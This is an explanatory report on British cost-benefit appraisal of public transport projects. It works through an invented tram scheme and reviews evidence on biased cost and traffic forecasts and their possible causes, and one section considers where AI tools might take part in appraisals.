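# AI-written cost-benefit appraisals and public infrastructure decisions

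## What a cost-benefit appraisal is and where AI enters it

A cost-benefit appraisal assesses what a project would cost society and what society would gain from it, compared with the alternatives. Analysts carry it out before a government commits the money, to help the government choose among roads, railways, hospitals and other public works. They forecast the project's effects over several decades, put a money value on as many of those effects as they can, and summarise the result in a few figures. The best known is the benefit-cost ratio (BCR), the value of the benefits divided by the value of the costs.

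Forecasts of this kind have long tended to err in the project's favour. AI systems can now do much of the forecasting, calculating and drafting, and they could repeat this bias, help correct it, or add new errors. The outcome depends a good deal on where in an appraisal analysts have to make choices, so this section builds one from the beginning.

### Building an appraisal for a tram line

Britain is a convenient example because HM Treasury, its finance ministry, publishes the rules in full and requires government departments to follow them. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), analysts first set out why the government needs to act and what it wants to achieve. They then draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist, analyse the shortlist in detail and name a preferred option. The shortlist always includes "business as usual", in which the government does nothing new, as a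 benchmark.

Now take an invented example. A city council wants to build a tram line from a suburb to the centre, along a route that buses already serve. The council is the sponsor, meaning the body that proposes a project and usually pays for its appraisal. (British guidance tends to say "promoter".)

The council's analysts first need a base case, which is a forecast of what would happen without the tram. They measure every benefit and cost as the difference between this forecast and a second one with the tram running. For infrastructure, both forecasts cover 60 years. The base case gets little attention because it describes a city where nothing is built, but the results depend heavily on it. If the analysts assume that buses will get slower every year as traffic grows, the tram's estimated time savings are larger. Nobody can check that assumption directly once the tram opens, because nobody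 can observe the city without it.

Analysts then forecast how many people will use the tram. Suppose passengers make 20 million bus trips a year along the route, the tram would cut ten minutes from each, and the faster service would attract another 14 million trips a year that people now make by car or do not make at all. The *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a panel's examination of Britain's appraisal methods for the Department for Transport, stressed that analysts have to model enough of the surrounding network to capture such new trips and any congestion that comes with them. Large models are slow and expensive, so analysts must judge early on how much of the network to include.

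The next step is to put money values on these changes. Saved time is central to many transport appraisals. The ministry values commuting and leisure time at a single national average derived from surveys, and business travel time at separate rates that vary with the mode of transport and the distance. Critics object that rail passengers can work on a laptop, so their travel time is not really lost, and that saving a minute or two is no use to anyone. The panel considered both objections and left the method largely unchanged. It pointed out that passenger numbers respond even to quite small timetable changes.

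Suppose an hour is worth £12, so the ten minutes the tram saves on each trip are worth £2. The 20 million existing trips then yield £40m a year. Each of the 14 million new trips counts for only £1, by a convention economists call the rule of half. New passengers who were already close to taking the bus gain nearly the full ten minutes, while those who only just choose the tram over driving gain almost nothing, and the average gain is about half. The new trips add £14m, for a total of £54m a year.

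In a real appraisal, analysts would also put money values on things such as noise, air quality and greenhouse gases, and would describe effects on landscape or historic buildings in words. They would mostly leave out knock-on effects such as new shops near the tram stops, because those shops tend to replace shops elsewhere. They may count them only where they have evidence of a net gain to the whole economy.

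A benefit that arrives in 30 years also counts for less than the same benefit today. Analysts first strip out general inflation and then discount: they divide a benefit that arrives in year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, £1,000 of benefit in year 30 has a present value of £412. Adding up the discounted £54m for each of the 60 years gives about £1,500m. (This keeps the rate at 3% throughout, for simplicity; official schedules have used a lower rate after year 30.)

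Suppose the tram costs £1,000m, all spent at the start, so the present value of its costs is also £1,000m. The present value of its benefits is £1,500m. Subtracting costs from benefits gives a net present value of £500m, and dividing benefits by costs gives a BCR of 1.5.

Moving an item from costs to negative benefits can change the BCR without changing the net present value. If £100m of the tram's costs is damage from carbon emissions during construction, an analyst could enter it as a negative benefit instead. The net present value would stay at £500m, but the BCR would rise from 1.5 to 1.56 (1,400 ÷ 900). HM Treasury recognises the ambiguity and asks analysts to explain how it affects their ratios.

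The rules also require an allowance for optimism bias, the unintended tendency to forecast lower costs and higher benefits than occur. Analysts must raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefit, ideally by the organisation's average error on similar projects. The panel doubted that this works well for costs. Witnesses had described estimates based on extremely outdated information, and the panel thought optimism adjustments had little value unless they varied with the details of each project.

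Finally, analysts run sensitivity tests, changing an assumption to see how the result changes. If the 14 million new trips never appear, the tram's benefits fall to about £1,100m and its BCR to 1.1. If the cost also overruns by a fifth, the BCR falls to 0.92, meaning the tram's costs exceed its monetised benefits. Analysts must also calculate switching values, the points at which an option stops being worthwhile. The tram's net present value reaches zero if costs rise by half or if benefits fall by a third.

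### Who writes it and who decides

Consultants do much of the work. According to the Department for Transport's panel, their clients sometimes cannot specify exactly what they need or judge the quality of what they get. Sponsors and consultants also have a reason to produce extra analysis, to cover every possible criticism while they seek funding. The panel noted that the funder, too, may lack the expertise to tell whether a consultant's estimate of the private investment a new line would attract is credible.

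The result then goes into a business case, a longer document that makes the strategic, economic, commercial, financial and managerial cases for the project. The appraisal supplies the economic case. For transport schemes, officials also condense the appraisal into a value-for-money category. The Department for Transport's *Value for money indicator 2017* explains that ministers see this category when they make investment decisions.

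The category starts from the BCR. The bands below come from the Department for Transport's *Value for Money Supplementary guidance on categories*, and the added column shows what they mean for a project that costs £1,000m.

| Category | BCR | Benefits needed if costs are £1,000m |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | above 4 | more than £4,000m |
| High | 2 to 4 | £2,000m to £4,000m |
| Medium | 1.5 to 2 | £1,500m to £2,000m |
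| Low | 1 to 1.5 | £1,000m to £1,500m |
| Poor | 0 to 1 | less than £1,000m |
| Very poor | negative | the project does net harm before anyone counts its cost |

The tram is exactly on the boundary between the low and medium bands, so almost any change in an assumption decides which label it gets. Officials can move a scheme out of its initial band to account for effects that are hard to value in money. Even experts sometimes get the bands wrong. The review panel, for example, wrote that a scheme with a BCR below 1.5 scores as "poor", which is harsher than the ministry's wording.

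### What changed in 2026

HM Treasury rewrote its guidance in February 2026, after a review found too much emphasis on BCRs. Under the new edition, analysts should not reject a proposal because its ratio falls below a threshold such as two. A project with a BCR of less than one may still be good value if it has large benefits that analysts cannot express in money, though it should face rigorous scrutiny. Value for money is now a "balanced judgement" that also covers risk, public spending and who gains or loses. Analysts can still use BCRs to compare options that serve the same objective, but not projects with different objectives.

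The Department for Transport's advisory panel, reporting three months later, disagreed with it on that last point. The panel judged BCRs comparable enough across most transport spending to help decide how much should go to, say, road or rail, and wanted them to have more influence on those decisions.

The ministry's bands look a lot like thresholds, though formally they aren't, and a scheme in the low band can still win approval. The Transport Planning Society (TPS) said in its commentary on the Treasury's review that most people who write transport business cases rely day to day on the Department for Transport's guidance and value-for-money framework more than on the Green Book itself. The ministry plans to update that guidance to reflect the new Green Book. Until practitioners absorb the change, a tram scheme with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 may well be received differently from one at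 1.45.

The second change was to the discount rate. The Treasury announced in September that it would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3% to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing" (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The web page where HM Treasury has published *The Green Book* since 2013 records the revision on 28 October, the day of the budget.

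The old rate came from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule. It added 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 2% because people in a growing economy will be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom (2026) argued in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written for the Treasury, that the growth figure was out of date because it was an average for 1949 to 1999. Their revised formula gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and other countries' practice. They added 1% because most projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. They also recommended that analysts stop testing alternative discount rates, so that everyone uses the same rate for a given risk and time horizon. Ministers accepted 15 of their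 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

At 3.5% for all 60 years, the same £54m a year from the tram comes to about £1,350m, and the BCR is 1.35. The cut in the rate raises the BCR to 1.5, with no change to the route or passenger forecast.

### Whether appraisals steer decisions

All this matters more if the people who decide pay attention to it, and the British evidence on that point pulls in two directions.

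HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) lists a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios (BCRs) among the findings of its review, which followed years of complaint that the rules kept public investment away from places outside London and the south-east. By contrast, the transport panel reported a belief that, in programmes combining transport with housing and other local investment, ministers and other final decision-makers may largely disregard appraisals because they find them unbelievable, incomprehensible or irrelevant. The panel was reporting testimony and did not try to measure how often this happens. The Treasury's finding also came from a consultation that included many people with a grievance against the ratio.

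Figures on approved spending are limited evidence that ministers follow appraisals, because a proper test would also need the rejected projects. In the Department for Transport's *Value for money indicator 2018*, schemes in the high and very high categories made up 80% of the spending that the ministry approved in 2015, 95% in 2016, 78% in 2017 and 57% in 2018. Poor schemes never made up more than 1%. A ministry that ignored its appraisals would be unlikely to produce that pattern by chance. But sponsors may drop weak schemes before anyone in government sees them, or adjust the assumptions until a weak scheme looks strong. Either habit would fill the approved list with high ratios even if ministers ignored them.

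The panel's other findings suggest that the ratio serves more as a threshold for projects to pass than as a way to rank them. The panel found wide differences in BCR between parts of the transport budget, partly because of the government's other spending objectives. If ministers had ranked everything by ratio, they would have shifted money until those differences shrank. The panel also learned that analysts are supposed to carry a small number of designs forward into detailed appraisal but rarely carry more than one. When only one goes forward, the choice between a tram, a better bus lane and a cheaper tram has already been made, and the appraisal can only strengthen or weaken the case for the remaining design.

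If that is right, a modest error in an appraisal matters most for schemes near the edge of a band, like the tram. It may make no difference to a scheme with a BCR of 5, or to one that a minister has already promised to voters.

### Four jobs for AI

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text and computer code. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as spreadsheets and code. Either could do several jobs in an appraisal, as could other kinds of AI that do not work with language. Different things can go wrong in each job, so it helps to separate four of them: estimating the inputs, calculating the result, writing the argument and reviewing somebody else's work.

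Estimating inputs means producing figures like the tram's 14 million new trips. The Department for Transport's panel recommended exploring AI for this, particularly "world models", which learn from data how an environment behaves and can then simulate the effects of a different policy. The panel gave no example of one being used in an appraisal, and the only paper it cited is about traffic control.

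Researchers are working on smaller parts of the problem. *Data-driven transport modelling without overfit* (2026) presents a data-driven transport model intended for decisions on large infrastructure projects. The model handles only one mode of transport so far, so it cannot predict how many drivers would switch to a tram. Its developers name public transport as an obvious next step. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* (Alsaleh and Farooq, 2025) addresses that kind of prediction by adapting language models to forecast which mode a traveller will choose.

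Most analysts would probably hand over calculation first. In June 2026 HM Treasury published short worked examples of discounting, benefit-cost ratios, sensitivity tests and optimism-bias adjustments, and an agent with a spreadsheet can follow them. The arithmetic for the tram takes a few lines. But it involves decisions, such as where to enter the emissions and how much traffic growth to assume in the base case, and an agent has to make them even when its instructions do not mention them.

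The written argument covers why the council needs a tram and how to weigh the benefits that have no price. This part matters more now that the Green Book has moved away from a single ratio. A "balanced judgement" consists largely of prose, which is harder to check than a calculated ratio, and fluent prose is what language models produce most easily.

Treasury officials already use AI for related writing. Treasury minister Lucy Rigby (2026) told Parliament in *Treasury: Artificial Intelligence* that officials use an internal tool called HMT-GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, alongside other evidence, to help produce policy drafts, but do not use AI to draft legislation. Her answer did not cover appraisals. The Department for Transport plans to use AI to help people understand its appraisal rules, which they would still apply themselves. Its *DfT appraisal modelling evaluation strategy for transport*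 lists AI tools, along with videos and easy guides, among the ways it will make its appraisal guidance more accessible in 2026 and 2027. This help is needed, since the panel found that some users could not tell which parts of the guidance applied to them.

The government has built an AI tool, Scout, to help review projects. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees major government projects with more than £805 billion of whole-life spending, and its review teams can spend days on bundles of up to 150 documents. NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects* describes how Scout analyses such documents in minutes against the authority's own review handbooks and links to specific pages for a human assessor to look up. An archived copy from July 2026 lists Scout as in testing. NISTA presents it as support for its assessors,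 and the description includes no results yet and does not mention checking benefit-cost calculations.

None of these uses is an AI-written appraisal. HM Treasury reports that the government is now publishing business cases for major projects consistently for the first time. If sponsors start to disclose AI authorship, outsiders will be able to find the disclosures there.

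## How inaccurate transport forecasts have been

An AI system that estimates costs or passenger numbers for an appraisal takes over work that researchers have long checked for accuracy, by comparing planners' forecasts for finished roads and railways with the recorded costs and traffic. Rail forecasts have been poor for both cost and passenger numbers. Road forecasts have been better, though many still miss by a wide margin. Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers around Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, and other specialists dispute some of it.

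### Error, bias and spread

The error in a forecast is the gap between the forecast and the outturn, which is the actual cost, traffic or benefit. Researchers usually express it as a percentage of the forecast. If planners expect 10,000 vehicles a day on a new road and 8,000 come, the error is −20%. Bias is the average error over many forecasts. A bias well away from zero means the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Spread is how far individual errors scatter around their average, and its usual measure is the standard deviation.

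A set of forecasts can have no bias and still be inaccurate. Suppose planners forecast 10,000 vehicles a day for each of four roads, and the actual counts are 5,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 15,000. The average count is 10,000, so the bias is zero. But actual traffic differs from the forecast by 20% on two roads and by 50% on the other two, and the standard deviation of the errors is 44%.

If all four roads instead carry 8,000 vehicles, the bias is −20% and there is no spread. An analyst who knew this could correct the next forecast by cutting it by a fifth. This correction would not work on the first set, because nobody could tell beforehand whether the next road would be one of the empty ones.

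Errors that vary a lot from project to project also make the ranking of projects unreliable. If every benefit-cost ratio is too high by the same proportion, the best project still ranks first, although some projects that look worthwhile are not.

### Costs

The best-known study of costs, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998. The sample includes 58 railways, 167 roads and 33 bridges and tunnels. The study compares each project's final construction cost with its budget at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation.

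The final cost was above the budget in 86% of the projects. The average overrun was 28%, with a standard deviation of 39%. Railways overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%. Overruns varied most for bridges and tunnels, with a standard deviation of 62%, so the average overrun is a poor guide to what any one bridge will cost.

The researchers used every project for which they could find reliable figures, rather than a random sample. They thought this probably understated the problem, since managers of a project that has gone badly over budget have little reason to open the accounts. Their one piece of evidence was a set of Swedish road projects from the country's auditor general, where managers had less say over which figures were released. Those projects had significantly higher overruns than the road sample as a whole. This is a useful check, but it covers one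 type of project in one country.

The group has since enlarged its database several times. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, used 2,062 public investments and looked at benefits as well as costs. The most recent version appears in a paper on a different subject. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, argue that projects made of many identical parts, such as solar farms, keep to their budgets better than one-off designs. To test this they compared costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, again in real terms and from the final decision to invest. Their results for transport, beside the earlier ones, look like this:

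| Project type | Average overrun, 2002 study | Average overrun, 2021 study | Average overrun, 2026 dataset | Share more than 50% over budget, 2026 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% (58 projects) | 40% (264) | 39% (372) | 27% |
| Tunnels | 34% (33, with bridges) | 36% (48) | 36% (69) | 28% |
| Bridges | 34% (33, with tunnels) | 32% (49) | 26% (61) | 21% |
| Roads | 20% (167) | 24% (869) | 15% (2,086) | 10% |

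The group built the later datasets partly from the earlier ones, so the agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks. The rail figure has stayed close to 40% while the sample grew more than sixfold. The road figure dropped from 24% to 15% between 2021 and 2026. If all the earlier roads are still in the database, the 1,217 new ones overran by about 9% on average. Most projects in the new dataset finished this century, so planners may have become better at estimating road costs. The new roads may also be smaller, or come from countries with better cost control. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

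Averages also hide how uneven the overruns are. Across all 23 project types in the 2026 dataset, the average overrun is about 52%, but nearly half of the projects came in on or under budget, and a minority with very large overruns pulls up the average. On average, nuclear waste stores, the worst type, cost 3.3 times their budgets, while solar farms, the best, were 1% over.

To describe the worst cases, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects whose cost exceeds x times the budget is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means more extreme overruns. They estimated α at 2.63 for the projects made of identical parts, so about 16% of those that exceed a given multiple of their budget also exceed twice that multiple. For all other projects they estimated 0.97, which raises that share to about half.

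When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean and the sample average tends to keep rising as the sample grows, so averages would be an unreliable basis for budgets. However, the estimate of 0.97 for the "everything else" group cannot be applied to roads or trams, because the group mixes roads and railways with nuclear plants and the Olympic Games, and just over half of it is IT projects.

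### Traffic

Most researchers have to use traffic as a proxy for a project's benefits. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) compared the traffic forecast at the time of the decision to build with the traffic counted in the first year of operation. Their sample covered 27 railways and 183 roads in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998.

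Passenger numbers on the railways were 51% below forecast on average. Of those railways, 84% fell short by more than a fifth, and none exceeded its forecast by more than a fifth. The researchers also express the same gap relative to actual passenger numbers, as an overestimate of 106%, which means planners had expected 206 passengers for every 100 who travelled.

The 51% figure excludes two railways in Karlsruhe, Germany, which attracted so many more passengers than forecast that the researchers treated them as statistical outliers. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5% and raises the standard deviation from 28% to 52%. The lower average seems fairer, since the Karlsruhe forecasts were errors too. It is also closer to the 34% average shortfall that Flyvbjerg and Bester found across 74 railways.

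A shortfall of this size wastes money even if the railway is a good idea. Forecasts for Bangkok's Skytrain, a $2 billion urban railway, were 2.5 times higher than its actual traffic when it opened. The company ended up running shortened trains, so the platforms were too long and many carriages stood idle in the depot.

The road forecasts followed the pattern of the four invented roads above. Traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average, a small bias in the opposite direction from rail, with a standard deviation of 44%. Half of the forecasts missed by more than 20% and a quarter by more than 40%. Traffic was at least 20% above forecast on 28% of roads and at least 20% below on 21%. An AI system that came within 20% on every road would be more accurate than about half of these human forecasts.

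The average error in road traffic forecasts is small, and its direction varies between samples. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data on 532 roads, traffic averaged 4% below forecast. NCHRP Report 934, a large American review of road traffic forecasts from 2020, also found traffic modestly below forecast on average, though individual forecasts typically missed by much more than that average.

Road managers most often blamed their forecasting errors on poor data about how many trips people make and on developers using land differently than the plans had assumed. Either problem can leave traffic above or below the forecast. Forecasts that are too low also cost money, because widening a busy road costs far more than building it wide in the first place. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Britain's National Audit Office found several roads that were too small because the forecasts had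 been too low.

Errors in toll-road forecasts have been closer to those for rail. Robert Bain compared forecast and actual traffic on toll roads for the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's and found that traffic on average fell well short of the forecasts. The 2005 study's data did not allow a comparison of toll roads with free ones, so its reassuring result for roads in general should not be applied to toll roads.

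These comparisons use first-year counts, which cover a small part of the 60 years over which a British appraisal adds up benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects that start below forecast tend to stay there. More than five years after it opened, for example, the Channel Tunnel had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and after 20 years the numbers had still not caught up. This is good support for using the first year to tell whether a forecast was too high, but weaker support for the size of the error over 60 years because, as Flyvbjerg and Bester say, later counts are rare.

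The other limit is that traffic is only one part of the benefits. Counting passengers does not test the base case or the value that analysts put on time saved. Errors in either could make forecasts of benefits more or less accurate than forecasts of traffic, and none of these researchers measured these errors.

### Whether forecasts have improved

In their 2002 cost study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no sign that forecasts had improved, despite decades of experience, better data and faster computers. They tested whether later decisions went with smaller overruns, using the 111 projects whose year of decision was known. The test gave p = 0.22, so chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about one time in five. A second test, using the year of completion for 246 projects, gave a similar result. Overruns varied so much that both tests could have missed a modest improvement, but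 the 2021 study, with a much larger sample that ran to 2013, did not find one either.

Rail passenger forecasts did not improve over the 30 years of the 2005 study. In preliminary results from America's Federal Transit Administration, 68% of 19 new rail projects fell more than a fifth short of their forecasts, compared with 84% in the study. This may be a sign of progress, but with only 19 projects the difference could easily be due to chance.

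The average error in Danish road traffic forecasts rose from 3% in the late 1970s to 55% in the late 1980s, when the forecasts were too low. Petrol prices had jumped in 1973 and 1979, wages had fallen, and Danes drove less for the first time in decades. Forecasters adjusted their models to fit those years, as if the change were permanent, and then traffic boomed. This can happen to any forecaster who relies on recent data, and a more sophisticated model would not have prevented it. Forecasts for a whole generation of projects can therefore be wrong in the same direction, even in a field where the long-run bias is small.

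Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, found no sustained reduction in the Olympic Games' cost overruns between 1960 and 2024, even though cities have staged the Games at regular intervals with a broadly similar list of events. They think the lessons get lost because each host city sets up a new organisation and dissolves it afterwards. A city building its first tram line is in a similar position.

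*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites research that found overruns in Norway fell sharply after the government brought in outside experts to check the first cost estimates. Together with the lower road figure in the 2026 dataset, this gives reason to think that cost estimates can improve. Nobody has yet produced comparable evidence for forecasts of rail passenger numbers.

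### Which budget to count from

A project has several budgets during its life. Suppose a council first announces a tram at £800m, the government decides to build it on an estimate of £1,000m, the council signs contracts for £1,250m, and the final bill is £1,400m. The overrun is 75% against the announcement, 40% against the estimate at the decision to build, and 12% against the contracts. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper, an economist and a contractor would each have reason to use a different one.

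The main issue in a long and bad-tempered dispute is which estimate to measure overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the methods and conclusions of the 2002 study. They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and that the contract budget is a better starting point. Designs are still changing when governments decide to build, and no international standard sets how detailed the estimate must be at that stage.

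Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. They said the contract price should be used to check whether contractors keep to their prices, and the estimate ministers had when they approved a project should be used to check whether their information was accurate. Appraisals concern the second question, and here the reply is convincing, because the contract price does not exist yet when ministers decide.

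A harder objection is that the project may change. The first light rail line in Los Angeles, the Blue Line, gained safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences along the way, at considerable cost. Critics say that in such cases the first estimate and the final bill are for two different projects. The 2002 study had already argued that sponsors often leave out items they could have foreseen needing. That is fair for safety work on a railway that crosses busy streets. But if a council later decides to extend its tram to a hospital, the extension also brings extra passengers, and it would be wrong to count its cost as a forecasting error.

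Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also called the sample unrepresentative and said it should have contained 383 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had themselves called it probably unrepresentative in 2002, and that the required sample size hardly depends on population size, so a poll needs the same number of people in Iceland as in the United States. They are right about sample size, but a statistically significant result from 258 projects does not correct for bias in how those projects entered the sample. Their defence therefore depends on their argument that the bias makes overruns look too small. The reply also lists removing outliers as a bad practice, although the 51% rail figure from 2005 was calculated with outliers removed.

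Australian evidence supported both sides of the argument. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which had concluded that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced costs. But its researchers had no early cost data for 68% of the projects in one dataset, and assumed that those projects had no early overruns. Among the 51 projects for which they collected the data by hand, 65% overran, and the average overrun was 52%. Love's earlier study of 58 Australian projects measured overruns from the contract and found them in 55 projects.

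In a second round of criticism, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) maintained in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the conclusions rest on a flawed method. Much of this later argument is about what causes overruns rather than how large they are.

Eliasson's Swedish figures help to settle part of the dispute. Eliasson, who works at Linköping University and the Swedish Transport Administration, followed the 292 projects in Sweden's national investment plans from 2010 to 2022. Projects enter the plan at an early planning stage, move to a late planning stage and then become ready for construction. Because he followed projects forward from the plans, he did not depend on someone having kept and released the accounts of finished projects.

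The cost estimates rose by 28% on average between the early and late planning stages, but by only about 7% after the final go-ahead. Most projects' estimates changed little even during planning, and a small group with very large increases accounted for most of the rise. Eliasson adjusted for construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation over these years, so the increases in real terms were somewhat larger than he reports.

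On these figures, Swedish ministers had fairly accurate cost estimates when they gave final approval. Overruns elsewhere vary widely. Eliasson cites an average overrun of 8% for Norwegian roads and 135% for roads paid for with American development aid, so a worldwide average for roads would be misleading for both.

The 7% is less reassuring than it sounds because the formal decision may not be the real one. Sweden's Transport Administration can drop projects when it revises the plan every four years, but it usually drops fewer than five and often none. If a project is almost certain to go ahead once it enters the plan, the real decision was based on the early estimate, which was much too low on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also note that the real decision often comes well before the formal one, and that overruns look considerably larger when measured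 from it.

A British council may promise a tram line to voters before the most accurate appraisal is ready. The early appraisal needs the most scrutiny because its estimates are the roughest.

### The tram with typical errors

In the invented example, the tram was forecast to cost £1,000m and bring benefits worth £1,500m, for a BCR of 1.5. If it costs 40% more and brings 25% less benefit, the cost is £1,400m, the benefits are £1,125m, and the BCR is 0.80. The expected gain of £500m becomes a loss of £275m, and the scheme falls from the bottom of the medium band to the poor band.

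Either error alone would have left the tram barely worth building, with a BCR of 1.07 after the cost overrun or 1.13 after the benefit shortfall. Together, their effects multiply. The outturn BCR is the forecast BCR times the ratio of actual to forecast benefits, divided by the ratio of actual to forecast costs, which gives 1.5 × 0.75 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.80.

Both errors are illustrative, but neither is extreme. A 40% cost overrun is about average for rail. A 25% shortfall in benefits corresponds to a much bigger loss of passengers. If all 20 million existing bus trips move to the tram, any shortfall has to come from the 14 million new trips, which count for half as much each. Losing 13.5 million of them cuts the yearly benefits by a quarter, from £54m to £40.5m, but cuts the total number of passengers by 40%, from 34 million to 20.5 million. That is almost exactly the average shortfall for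 rail in the 2005 study with Karlsruhe included.

The calculation also assumes that the £1,000m includes no allowance for optimism bias. If the council's analysts had already added, say, 20%, the remaining overrun would be smaller.

The table applies the same calculation to the average ratios of actual to forecast costs and benefits that Flyvbjerg and Bester found for each type of project. This assumes that benefits fall short by the same proportion as first-year traffic.

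| Project type | Actual ÷ forecast cost | Actual ÷ forecast benefit | What a forecast BCR of 1.5 becomes | Forecast BCR needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.68 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

On these averages, a rail scheme with a forecast BCR of 2, which the Department for Transport would put on the border of "high" value for money, would fail to cover its costs, while a road with the same forecast would comfortably cover them. This is a problem for a ministry that compares BCRs between road and rail, as the Department's advisory panel wants the Department to do, unless analysts have corrected each forecast for past forecasting errors on that type of scheme.

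Flyvbjerg and Bester write that typical appraisals overstate benefit-cost ratios by 50% to 200%, and that cost-benefit analysis in its present form is "worse than worthless" because it misleads the people who rely on it. Their average overstatement for rail, 112%, falls within that range, but their averages for roads (29%) and bridges (38%) fall below it. These figures are rough, since most projects in their data had a cost record or a benefit record but not both.

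The researchers had both cost and benefit data for 327 projects, which give an idea of how much individual cases vary. Higher benefits made up for the cost overrun in about one-fifth of these projects. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45% more than forecast and brought 90% more benefit. Errors of the same size would have raised the tram's BCR from 1.5 to 1.97.

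## Optimism, misrepresentation and selection as explanations

Researchers who agree that rail forecasts have been far too favourable, and road cost forecasts somewhat too favourable, still disagree about why. One possible explanation is optimism bias, in which forecasters sincerely expect too much. Another is strategic misrepresentation, in which sponsors and their consultants skew the figures to win approval. A third is the selection effect, in which governments tend to pick the projects whose forecasts happen to be too favourable. Selection can produce disappointing projects even when every forecaster is honest and competent.

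In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) call optimism "delusion" and misrepresentation "deception", and give bad luck as the third possible explanation. Unlike ordinary bad luck, selection pushes results in a predictable direction.

### Optimism

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People underestimate how long their plans will take and what they will cost, even when they know that similar plans usually overran. Kahneman later gave an example from a school textbook he helped write. The team guessed that it needed about two more years, but the book took eight years. After the team had guessed, one member, an expert on such projects, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had not used this knowledge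 in his own guess.

The error arises because people build the forecast from the details of the project, adding up the time or money each step should need. Every step may look likely to go to plan even though the project as a whole is unlikely to. If a tram line depends on ten independent steps, and each has a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is 35%. Forecasters could instead set most of the details aside and look at what happened to similar projects.

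Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), applied this contrast to infrastructure. A council's engineers can price the track, stops and vehicles carefully and still leave out an unmapped sewer. The record of earlier tram lines includes the cost of such surprises, even if nobody can predict which one will turn up next. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), guidance for the Department for Transport, he warned that forecasters would gradually stop using this record and go back to studying the project in front of them. Judging by past cost forecasts, he estimated a 90% likelihood that this would bring optimism bias back.

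Flyvbjerg's main objection to optimism as the whole explanation is that professional forecasters ought to learn from their mistakes, yet cost overruns showed no improvement over decades. But forecasters can learn only if they find out how their forecasts turned out. Næss, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting inaccuracies*, suggest that some never have to compare their estimates with what happened. Those forecasters could stay optimistic throughout their careers.

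Optimism also doesn't easily explain why rail forecasts were far too high and road traffic forecasts were not. Forecasters who were simply hopeful about new infrastructure should have overestimated the use of both.

### Misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg's explanation is mainly political. If forecasters only lacked good data or models, he argues, overestimates and underestimates would be about equally common, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. If forecasters were only optimistic, they would learn from their mistakes. Neither happened, so he concludes that many of the errors are deliberate and persist because they are rewarded. In *Misrepresentation Drives Projects*, a short statement for the construction magazine ENR, he quotes a traffic forecaster who says that the minister presses his advisers, the advisers press the consultants, and the forecasts get "talked up".

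The idea predates his data. In *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992), Pickrell studied eight American cities where forecasts had led officials to prefer rail to cheaper options. He found that neither wrong inputs to the passenger models nor later design changes could explain the forecasting errors. He argued that federal grants and earmarked taxes gave local officials little reason to want accurate figures. The planning scholar Martin Wachs wrote in *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990) that many forecasters were deeply distressed that their work had to serve as both technical advice and advocacy.

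The British evidence comes from interviews that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used for the 2004 guidance. They list 13 interviewees, including officials, project directors and consultants. At the time, central government generally paid for major local transport schemes in full, and it had promised about 25 new tram lines by 2010. Councils competed for the money but did not have to share the cost of overruns. The government had also not yet cancelled any major scheme over its costs once the scheme had passed the business case. A low estimate therefore improved a council's chances of getting a tram, with almost no financial penalty later.

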